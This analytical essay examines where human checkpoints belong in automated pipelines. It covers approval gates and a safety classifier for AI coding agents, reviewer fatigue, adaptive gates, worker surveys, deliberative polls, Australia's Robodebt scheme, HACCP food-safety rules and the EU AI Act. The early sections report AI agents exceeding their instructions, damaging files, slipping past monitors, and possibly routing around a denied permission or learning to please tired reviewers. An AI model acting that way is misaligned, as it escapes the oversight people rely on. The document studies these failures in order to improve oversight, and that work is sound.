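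|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were apparently hard for both the testers and the classifier to catch. If the testers had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

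The catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who approve everything quickly may get through more requests.

The 13.6% figure may understate the share of dangerous commands that people catch in real work, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic wrote that auto mode may be a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. Even if real users catch three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they still miss more than half.

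Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

Users supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same research, puts the figure above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each action in advance to monitoring the agent. That could be a sensible use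 of their attention, but neither figure measures whether they interrupt at the right moments.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and the approval request gave too little information to judge in 31. Some reports involved both problems.

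Approving a whole plan in advance doesn't remove the problem. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks such as currency transactions and then oversaw each step. Macedo cites the study as a warning that users too readily trust plans that look plausible, and concludes that the human check belongs at the irreversible step. The study used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes, but their bad plans may also look more plausible.

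Over-reliance means accepting an automated output without checking it closely enough to find its errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it gets worse with use, because people who delegate a task lose the skill and awareness they need to oversee it.

Research on people working with AI more generally also gives little reason to assume that adding a person helps. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the person, and better than the person alone where the person was better than the AI.

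That average doesn't carry over directly to approval gates. Adding a person to a classifier can reduce the number of dangerous commands caught if the person can overrule the classifier. If either one can block a command on its own, adding the person cannot reduce that number, though it adds delay and false alarms.

### Would fewer requests restore attention?

A defender of human approval can reply that these reviewers could not have done the job well, because most of their requests were trivial and many showed too little information to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Reviewers might pay attention again if they received fewer requests with better information.

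Anthropic's data offers some evidence that users don't approve everything by reflex. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with only 3% of individual permission requests. But a user may reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

Yan's experiment is a more direct test, and its results go against the reply. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group had to allow or refuse every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight routine actions through. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

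| Who decided when to ask | People | Average requests | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed approval | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| An AI model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The AI model's group saw all seven unrequested actions, with far fewer routine actions around them. It still approved slightly more of the seven than the group that saw everything, so seeing fewer requests did not make these people more careful.

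The third group did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan does not establish why, but setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is also less reliable, because people in this group saw only the actions their rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment.

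Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, but their order stays the same.

The experiment does not rule out the reply. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anybody, and Anthropic found its lowest catch rate after 50 or more. Yan also gave all three groups the same description of each action, so the study tests the effect of fewer requests but not of better information. There is little evidence on whether better information helps, though the new interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did not make people meaningfully more accurate.

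People's preferences can't determine where approval gates should go, because the gates they prefer may not catch more errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. A company could test which gates catch more errors by planting dangerous commands and separately varying the number of approval requests and the information in them.

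*Approve What, Exactly?* simulated tired reviewers and found that cutting approval requests helped only when the remaining requests were the ones that mattered. Fatigue is an assumption of the model, but the condition would hold for any reviewer, even one whose attention recovers, because nobody can refuse a dangerous action they never see.

### Gates that learn from past approvals

Some systems try to learn from the reviewer which requests matter. In AutoResearchClaw, uncertainty pauses become more frequent at stages where the researcher often overrides the system, while stages with consistently high approval proceed without pausing. Salerno and colleagues describe other systems that learn from developers' feedback or predict a user's future permissions from past ones.

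This works well if approval means that the person checked the work and found it sound. If it means that the person clicked without reading, a careless approver teaches the system to stop asking. Suppose, as an illustration, that a gate disappears once a reviewer approves more than 95% of the work, and that reviewers never reject correct work:

| | Work containing an error | Catch rate | Approved | What happens to the gate |
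|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky step, careful reviewer | 10% | 80% | 92% | It stays |
| Risky step, careless reviewer | 10% | 10% | 99% | It disappears |
| Safe step, careful reviewer | 1% | 80% | 99.2% | It disappears |

The approval rate barely distinguishes a safe step from a risky one with a careless reviewer, since both can have high rates. If gates are removed wherever the rate is high, the risky step loses the gate it needs, and there are no further review decisions to reveal the mistake.

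A less formal version of this already affects Claude Code. Anthropic examined some of the dangerous actions that the classifier had missed. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower version that works through training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce whatever tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those outputs would make careful review harder still. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not something they have observed.

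Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. They also want systems to distinguish refusing one action from rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to delete a folder could look for another way to empty it.

Adaptive gates are still worth having, because requiring approval for everything wears reviewers out. Planting known errors could correct for careless review by measuring what share of errors a reviewer catches. Dividing the share of work the reviewer rejects by this catch rate gives an estimate of how often errors occur. For the careless reviewer in the table, the estimate is 1% ÷ 10%, or 10%, which correctly identifies the step as risky. For the safe step, it is 0.8% ÷ 80%, or 1%. The estimate depends on reviewers catching planted errors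 about as often as real ones, and false alarms would inflate it.

After removing a gate, the system should also keep sending a small random sample of work to a person to detect any rise in errors. For severe and irreversible actions, a run of approvals, however long, should not be enough to remove the gate, because a serious error may not have occurred yet.

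## What workers, citizens and benefit recipients can contribute

Specialists make most decisions about checkpoints. They include the clinicians and physicists on a hospital's FMEA team, Google's engineers and the vendors of AI agents. An organisation can also ask the people who do the work, the general public, or the people whose cases go through the pipeline. A survey records what these people want, while deliberation lets them discuss the question before they answer. People with direct experience of a pipeline can warn that it is going wrong, even if nobody has asked them.

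A preference for more checking is a value judgement, while a warning that the software will produce wrong bills is a forecast. The two are easy to confuse. In Yan's experiment, some people chose to have the assistant ask them first. Their preference was presumably sincere, but the checkpoint worked badly because they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

### A survey of 1,500 workers

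Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks that people do on a computer, such as analysing credit data to judge the risk of a loan. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. Separately, 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks, with at least two experts for each. Both groups used a five-level "Human Agency Scale":

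| Level | How the person and the AI agent share the task |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the task alone |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to do its best work |
| H3 | The two are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks, not much more than the 20% expected if they chose at random. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, which leaves about 26% where the experts chose the higher level. Experts thought AI could mostly work alone in 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents, and the largest disagreements were often over these jobs.

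It is unclear what the workers' ratings measure. Shao and colleagues call them the "desired" level of human involvement, but the survey asked how much collaboration workers would need with the AI to complete the task effectively. A travel agent who chose H4 may have expected the AI to make mistakes or wanted to keep the job. Both motives appear elsewhere in the survey. About 28% of workers expressed worries or negative feelings about using AI in their work. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared that it would replace them. Workers were also somewhat less willing to automate tasks they enjoyed. An employer should take all of these responses seriously, but only the distrust of accuracy is a claim about where errors occur, and the employer can test it.

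The experts' ratings are not a reliable standard for judging the workers either. Experts agreed with each other only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they were judging the AI of early 2025. They rated mathematicians as one of only two occupations that mostly needed continuous human involvement, a judgement that advances in AI have since made out of date.

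Each rating applies to a whole task, so even a perfect one would not show where in the task to put a checkpoint. A credit analyst who chooses H3, for example, has not said whether a person should check the figures before the software uses them or the recommendation at the end. The ratings also come from few workers, on average no more than about eight per task. A lender would learn more by asking its own analysts which mistakes they expect and at which step they could spot them.

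### Deliberative polling on AI agents

Few people have thought about when an AI agent should ask for permission, so an ordinary poll may record little more than a first guess. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, tries to find out what people would think if they knew more about a subject. It usually works as follows:

1. The organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population and poll its members.
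2. Participants receive briefing materials that set out the arguments on each side. Outside reviewers check the materials for accuracy and balance.
3. Participants discuss the issue in small groups and prepare questions.
4. Experts with different views answer the questions in a joint session.
5. The organisers ask the original poll questions again and measure how opinions have changed.

A control group can answer both polls without deliberating. Suppose support for mandatory approval rises from 50% to 65% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group. Something outside the event, such as a news story, probably explains five points of the participants' 15-point rise, and deliberation explains about ten.

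Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, used the method in November 2025 for an "Industry-Wide Forum" on AI agents. The lab convened the forum with companies that wanted public feedback on questions they faced in developing agents, according to the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal joined first, followed by DoorDash and Microsoft.

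Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 participants from the United States and India met on an online platform with AI assistance. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials, and some also answered participants' questions. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses. They became more open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent finalises it. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of making assumptions.

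Requiring approval before an action is final puts the checkpoint at a specific point, the same one Doshi and colleagues chose for emails containing private information. But Stanford's announcement gives no percentages or before-and-after figures, so it doesn't show what share of participants supported this safeguard or whether deliberation changed anyone's mind. It quotes executives at Cohere and Meta who welcomed the exercise, but names no product or policy that changed because of it. The companies also stand to gain from this finding, since it suggests that an approval button would make people more willing to use agents for risky tasks.

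Stanford has run related exercises. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on an earlier forum with Meta about AI chatbots. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 forum on a Colorado law's rules for algorithms that make decisions about people. The forum had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups. With 52 people, the margin of error on a percentage is about 14 points either way, so a view held by 60% of the Colorado participants could be a minority view in the state.

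Public deliberation is well suited to finding out what people would give up for more oversight. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that advised the industry forum, asks how to trade off convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight. Engineers have no special expertise in making these trade-offs, and a representative sample of people has a better claim than a company to speak for the public.

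But people may support an approval step because they expect the user to notice a wrong payment. In Anthropic's planted-error test, only 13.6% of professional testers refused a dangerous command. The organisers of a future forum could include results like this in the briefing materials of half the small groups, chosen at random. If support for approval fell in those groups, it had depended partly on overestimating how often users catch errors. If support didn't fall, participants probably value making the final decision even when they are likely to miss the error. That would still be a reason to include the approval step, but the company would need some other protection against errors.

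### Robodebt: removing the officer who checked the debts

The people caught up in Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, saw its pipeline fail for years, an experience that participants in a forum may not have. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

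Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight. Recipients report that income to Centrelink, the benefits service, then part of the Department of Human Services (DHS). Employers report pay to the tax office, often as a total for the whole year. Software compared the two records and flagged discrepancies.

Before Robodebt, a discrepancy only started an investigation. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues write in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that the compliance officer then asked the person for payslips or other evidence and, if that failed, generally wrote to the employer for payroll records. Officers could spread annual earnings evenly over the period only after trying every possible way of finding the actual fortnightly income. DHS warned in its own guideline that this averaging could make a debt too high or too low.

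This officer was a human checkpoint between the data match and the debt. DHS could review about 20,000 discrepancies a year in this way and chose those most likely to reveal a large overpayment. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years to review at the old rate. The full online system, launched in September 2016, sent about 20,000 letters a week. People had to go online to explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, failed to explain it or confirmed the annual total, the software averaged their income and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

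A simplified example shows why averaging fails. Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $150. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the second half. The employer reports $26,000 for the year.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
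| Benefit paid per fortnight | $0 | $550 (correct) |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit the software thinks was due | Not relevant, as no benefit was paid | $125 |
| False debt | None | $425 per fortnight, or $5,525 in total |

The person reported everything correctly but now appears to owe $5,525, or about $6,078 with the penalty. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that averaging works badly for casual workers and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

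Robodebt in effect made recipients the reviewers, though they often lacked the evidence. DHS's website told people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about income from up to five years earlier, and some employers had closed. Many letters went to old addresses, since former recipients had no reason to tell Centrelink when they moved. The software went ahead when recipients didn't reply, as Google's did when nobody objected to the quota cut. DHS also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. This saved staff time but made it harder for DHS to learn what was going wrong.

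DHS employees designed the change and sent it to ministers in February 2015. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, approved further work on it, including work on the legal changes his department had said were necessary. Cabinet then approved the scheme without those changes. The proposal it saw did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal problem had disappeared, according to extracts in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

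The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The savings depended on removing the officers from most cases. Nobody had properly evaluated how often the new process would produce a wrong debt, and DHS had consulted no outside welfare groups.

### The warnings

Many people identified the problem, some before the scheme began. The table draws on the Royal Commission's overview, the passages collected in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, and Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023).

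| When | Who gave the warning | What they said | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services | Averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and the debts might be wrong | The proposal to Cabinet left averaging out |
| 2014 | Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS | The proposal was going forward without testing | DHS launched the online system without properly evaluating its pilot |
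| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services | Averaging produced wrong debts, people could not get old records, and debt collectors arrived without warning | Ministers defended the scheme |
| January 2017 | A Centrelink worker, through a journalist | The system made five kinds of error, such as counting the same income twice | DHS called the claims incorrect but added a manual check |
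| From 2017 | Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals | Averaging alone could not prove a debt | DHS corrected the individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, Clayton Utz | The law did not allow averaging of this kind | The advice stayed in draft |

The lawyers' warning was a prediction, which the Federal Court confirmed in November 2019 when it declared that averaged income data could not establish a debt. That month, the government also stopped relying on that data alone. The recipients' complaints described harm that had already happened. But if DHS had consulted recipients and their advocates before the launch, they could probably have predicted some of the problems, such as the missing payslips and the old addresses.

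DHS also had a forecast from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that DHS could therefore expect about 60% of its planned reviews to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The forecast was too low, perhaps because some people who responded only confirmed the annual total, not realising that the software would average it.

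The Centrelink worker also reported that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. DHS still had officers working on these cases, but under that instruction they could not act as checkpoints. The radiotherapy physicists who uploaded outlines without examining them did not act as checkpoints either, although nobody had forbidden them to look.

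Outside review failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate given the information DHS had. Meers and colleagues, who worked in the Ombudsman's office, repeated this but added that a debt would be accurate only if the person was ready, willing and able to enter the right information. Ministers cited the Ombudsman's report for years as proof that the scheme was sound. The Royal Commission later found that both departments had misled the Ombudsman.

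### Costs and findings up to 2026

Justice Beach puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people, and later agreed to refund it and cancel the rest. A first class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. Documents from the Royal Commission then supported a further claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation.

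About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the Robodebt settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Many can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says payments should begin before the end of 2026.

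The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That matches the unlawful debts plus the two settlements, but the government was never owed most of that money. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) gives a net cost of $565 million before the second settlement. Adding that settlement brings the loss to about $1.1 billion, which is probably closer to the real budget cost. Neither total measures the harm to recipients. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them, and the second settlement covers some bereaved relatives who developed a psychiatric illness.

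In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while the 2015 Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at that department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

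Given these findings, better consultation could have done only a limited amount. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting frontline staff when new programmes are designed, and welfare groups before the benefits system is changed. It also asked the government to consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. These measures would make problems harder to overlook, but consultation works only if the warning reaches someone able and willing to stop the pipeline. The lawyers had already been consulted in 2014, and the scheme went ahead anyway.

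### Preferences and forecasts

Participants can help most with estimating the harm per error in the expected-loss formula. A benefit recipient knows what it is like to receive a false demand for thousands of dollars while living on benefits, whereas an official may see the false debt as an accounting mistake that a refund corrects.

How much these judgements affect where a checkpoint should go depends on the error rate. Suppose that reviewing a debt costs $300 and that the officer catches every error. If 60% of debts are wrong, the review is worthwhile whenever a false debt does more than $500 of harm ($300 ÷ 0.6). Nearly everyone would agree that it does, whatever their views on welfare. If only 1% of debts are wrong, the harm would have to exceed $30,000, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it does. A citizens' panel would be useful in the second case. Robodebt was much closer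 to the first, so the government mainly needed to act on the evidence it had.

People who deal with an automated system directly can notice failures that its designers cannot see, but their complaints are an incomplete record of those failures. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the software had calculated a debt, and some people paid money they did not owe because they could not prove otherwise. Anyone who believes a false debt is real has no reason to complain. People who benefit from an error also have little reason to report it.

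Robodebt could also make warnings look more reliable than they are. The Royal Commission looked for warnings because the scheme had failed, and nobody holds a similar inquiry into a programme that succeeded despite its critics. Suppose that ten out of 100 new systems fail, and that staff warn against all ten but also against 45 of the other 90. A system they warned against would have only an 18% chance of failing, compared with 10% for all new systems. An organisation that added a checkpoint after every warning would soon have too few reviewers.

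An agency can often check a specific warning with much less work. DHS could have taken 500 cases at random, obtained the payroll records and compared the correct debts with the averaged ones. Its existing officers did 20,000 reviews a year, so 500 cases would have taken them about nine days. DHS would then have known whether the lawyers and the Centrelink worker were right about the debts, without having to decide how far to trust them.

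Neither Shao and colleagues' survey nor Stanford's account of the industry forum compares participants' answers with later failures, so neither shows how well workers or citizens forecast them. An organisation could test this when it introduces a pipeline. Before the launch, engineers, frontline staff and the people affected would each list the failures they expect and estimate how common each will be. Six months later, auditors who had not seen the lists would examine a random sample of cases. Hospitals have similarly compared FMEA lists with incident reports, but a random sample would also include failures that nobody reported. If benefit recipients foresaw serious errors that the engineers had missed, the organisation would have good reason to include recipients in the risk analysis team.

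## Food safety law and the EU AI Act: who must decide

In most of the cases so far, whoever ran the pipeline also decided where people would check it, and could decide that nobody would. A law can limit that freedom by naming the checkpoint. It can also let the organisation choose but require proof that the choice works, as food safety law has done for decades. The human oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act do a little of both, but as of December 2026 they do not apply yet.

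### From space food to a legal duty

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is a method for deciding which steps of a food process need a control. The food company Pillsbury developed it from about 1960 with NASA and the US Army's Natick laboratories, to make safe food for astronauts. Testing the finished food was not enough, because each test destroys a pack and rare contamination takes many tests to find. If one pack in 1,000 is contaminated, a laboratory has to test about 3,000 packs for a 95% chance of finding a contaminated one. Pillsbury instead controlled the steps that could make the food unsafe.

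The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body that sets international food standards, adopted HACCP guidelines in 1993. The current version is in its *General Principles of Food Hygiene* and includes a decision tree that Codex revised in 2022. EU law requires food businesses other than farms to have HACCP-based procedures, and US law requires HACCP plans for meat, poultry, seafood and juice.

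A critical control point is a step where control is essential to prevent a significant hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. A machine often applies the control, so the term covers more than human checkpoints.

### Apple juice in the decision tree

The plant's team takes each significant hazard and asks up to four questions at each step:

1. Can good hygiene practices, such as cleaning, control the hazard at this step? If so, the step is not a critical control point.
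2. Does a specific control for the hazard exist at this step? If not, the team moves on to later steps.
3. Will a later step deal with the hazard? If so, that later step should be the critical control point.
4. Can this step deal with it? If so, this is a critical control point. If not, the plant has to change the step, the process or the product.

Apple juice has at least two serious hazards. Apples can pick up dangerous *E. coli* bacteria from animal droppings, and mould on rotten apples produces a toxin called patulin. A plausible set of answers for a juice plant looks like this:

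| Step and hazard | 1. Hygiene enough? | 2. Control here? | 3. Later step deals with it? | 4. This step can? | Critical control point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing, *E. coli* | No | Yes, a sanitising wash | Yes, pasteurising | – | No |
| Pressing, *E. coli* | No | No | – | – | No |
| Pasteurising, *E. coli* | No | Yes, heat | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Sorting, patulin | No | Yes, removing rotten apples | No, heat does not destroy patulin | Yes | **Yes** |

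The same plant therefore needs a control near the end for one hazard and near the start for the other. If the plant stopped pasteurising to sell raw juice, the answer to question 3 for washing would change. The wash probably couldn't kill enough bacteria, so under question 4 the team would have to redesign the process.

Question 3 favours the last step that can deal with a hazard. This is sensible for bacteria, which heat kills however they got into the juice, but riskier for errors in information. A team applying the tree to Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline might drop the check after extraction and rely on a final reviewer who never sees the filings. The team can rely on the tree's answer only if it knows what the later step catches.

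### Validation and verification

Codex requires the plant to check the team's answer. The plant must validate its controls, which means obtaining evidence that they can control the hazard if staff carry them out properly. It must also verify them, which means checking that they are working as intended.

For juice, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a treatment that cuts the most resistant relevant germ by a factor of 100,000. Heat kills bacteria at a roughly constant rate, so the number of survivors after *t* seconds is

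N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

where N₀ is the starting number and D is the time that kills 90% of them. For acidic apple juice, the FDA recommends 71.1 °C for six seconds. If six seconds gives exactly the required reduction, D is 1.2 seconds. Juice that flows through too fast and gets only 4.8 seconds would then have ten times as many survivors. The plant can validate the pasteuriser with published studies and measurements of its own equipment. It verifies the control by calibrating thermometers, reviewing temperature records and watching staff do their checks.

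Although validation is ideally done in advance, a new American meat plant can take up to 90 days of operation to complete its initial validation, and a juice plant has up to 12 months. The juice plant must then validate again at least once a year, and whenever it changes the process in a way that could affect the hazards.

The plant chooses the control points, and the government inspects the plan, the records and the facility. This can fail if inspectors don't question the plan. In *Meat and Poultry* (2002), the US General Accounting Office reported that federal inspectors were not expected to judge whether a plant's plan was scientifically sound. The specialists who could judge this had reviewed very few plants, and their reviews found plans that left out likely hazards.

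### Contamination and illness after HACCP rules

The largest body of evidence comes from American meat and poultry plants. A 1996 rule introduced HACCP at large plants in January 1998 and at the smallest two years later. In *Testing for Salmonella in Raw Meat and Poultry Products* (2002), Rose, Hill and colleagues analysed 98,204 samples that inspectors took between 1998 and 2000. They found that *Salmonella* was less common in most products than it had been in surveys before the rule.

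About 20% of whole chickens carried *Salmonella* before the rule. In the government's tests, the share was 11.5% in 2002, rose to 16.3% in 2005, and fell to 7.3% in 2008. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the government could not shut a plant just for failing its *Salmonella* standard, which may have weakened the incentive to keep contamination down.

These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and the tests were not a random sample of national production. The 1996 rule introduced *Salmonella* limits and compulsory *E. coli* testing along with HACCP, so the figures can't isolate the effect of HACCP. Illness is even harder to attribute, since people catch *Salmonella* from many foods.

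The evidence from juice supports the same conclusion. Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe (2008), in *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States*, counted 21 outbreaks with 1,366 illnesses between 1995 and 2005. They found fewer outbreaks after the juice rule began to take effect in 2002. In 2005, though, unpasteurised orange juice from a company that was not complying with the rule made more than 150 people ill.

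*E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef is the case that bears most directly on who should decide. Under the 1996 rule, each plant judged for itself whether this bacterium was reasonably likely to occur in its products. Some concluded that it was not and so had no critical control point for it, while others making similar products did. In October 2002 the US Food Safety and Inspection Service told raw beef plants to reassess their plans because of evidence that the bacterium was more common than previously thought. The share of ground beef samples testing positive fell from 0.78% in 2002 to 0.30% in 2003 and 0.17% in 2004. Other measures were introduced at the same time, so the reassessments may not explain the whole decline. But some plants' first answers had clearly been too optimistic, and it took a regulator with data from the whole industry to reopen the question.

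Two factories making the same frankfurters can lawfully have critical control points in different places. American rules for ready-to-eat meat give plants three ways to control *Listeria*, a bacterium that can contaminate food after cooking. A plant can treat the product after cooking and also use an ingredient or process that limits the bacterium's growth, do just one of these, or rely on sanitation alone. A post-cooking treatment has to be in the HACCP plan, but sanitation can be part of a general hygiene programme. Sanitation alone gives weaker protection, and the government more often tests products from plants that rely on it.

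### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act assigns oversight duties to both the provider, which sells a high-risk AI system it developed or had developed, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk uses include some in education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Robodebt's income averaging might have fallen outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover fixed rules that people wrote.

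The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
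- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The *Article 26* published by activeMind.legal also includes a paragraph preserving the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. Neither text sets a maximum workload or a minimum time per case.

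This division separates knowledge of a risk from control over it. The provider must make overseers aware of over-reliance, but over-reliance depends heavily on how many cases each person reviews and how rarely the system is wrong, and those conditions arise in the deployer's operations. A juice plant, by contrast, chooses and runs its own critical control point.

For most systems, the Act does not specify where in the pipeline a person should look, or whether anybody must approve an output before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, where the legislators set a human checkpoint themselves. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

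Suppose a system wrongly matches ten people at a stadium and each verifier would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If the verifiers judge independently, an average of 0.4 people would wrongly face action (10 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second always agrees with the first, the average is two. The word "separately" in the Act suggests independence, but it does not clearly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer. In Cymek's experiment, seeing that answer made second inspectors less thorough. The Act's recitals, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, also allow one of the two to be the person operating the system.

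The Act is most definite about the two-person rule, but EU or national legislators can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Its absence might do the most harm in these areas, because a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. An amending law changed this shortly beforehand. It took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

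| High-risk systems | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market on the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a design change |

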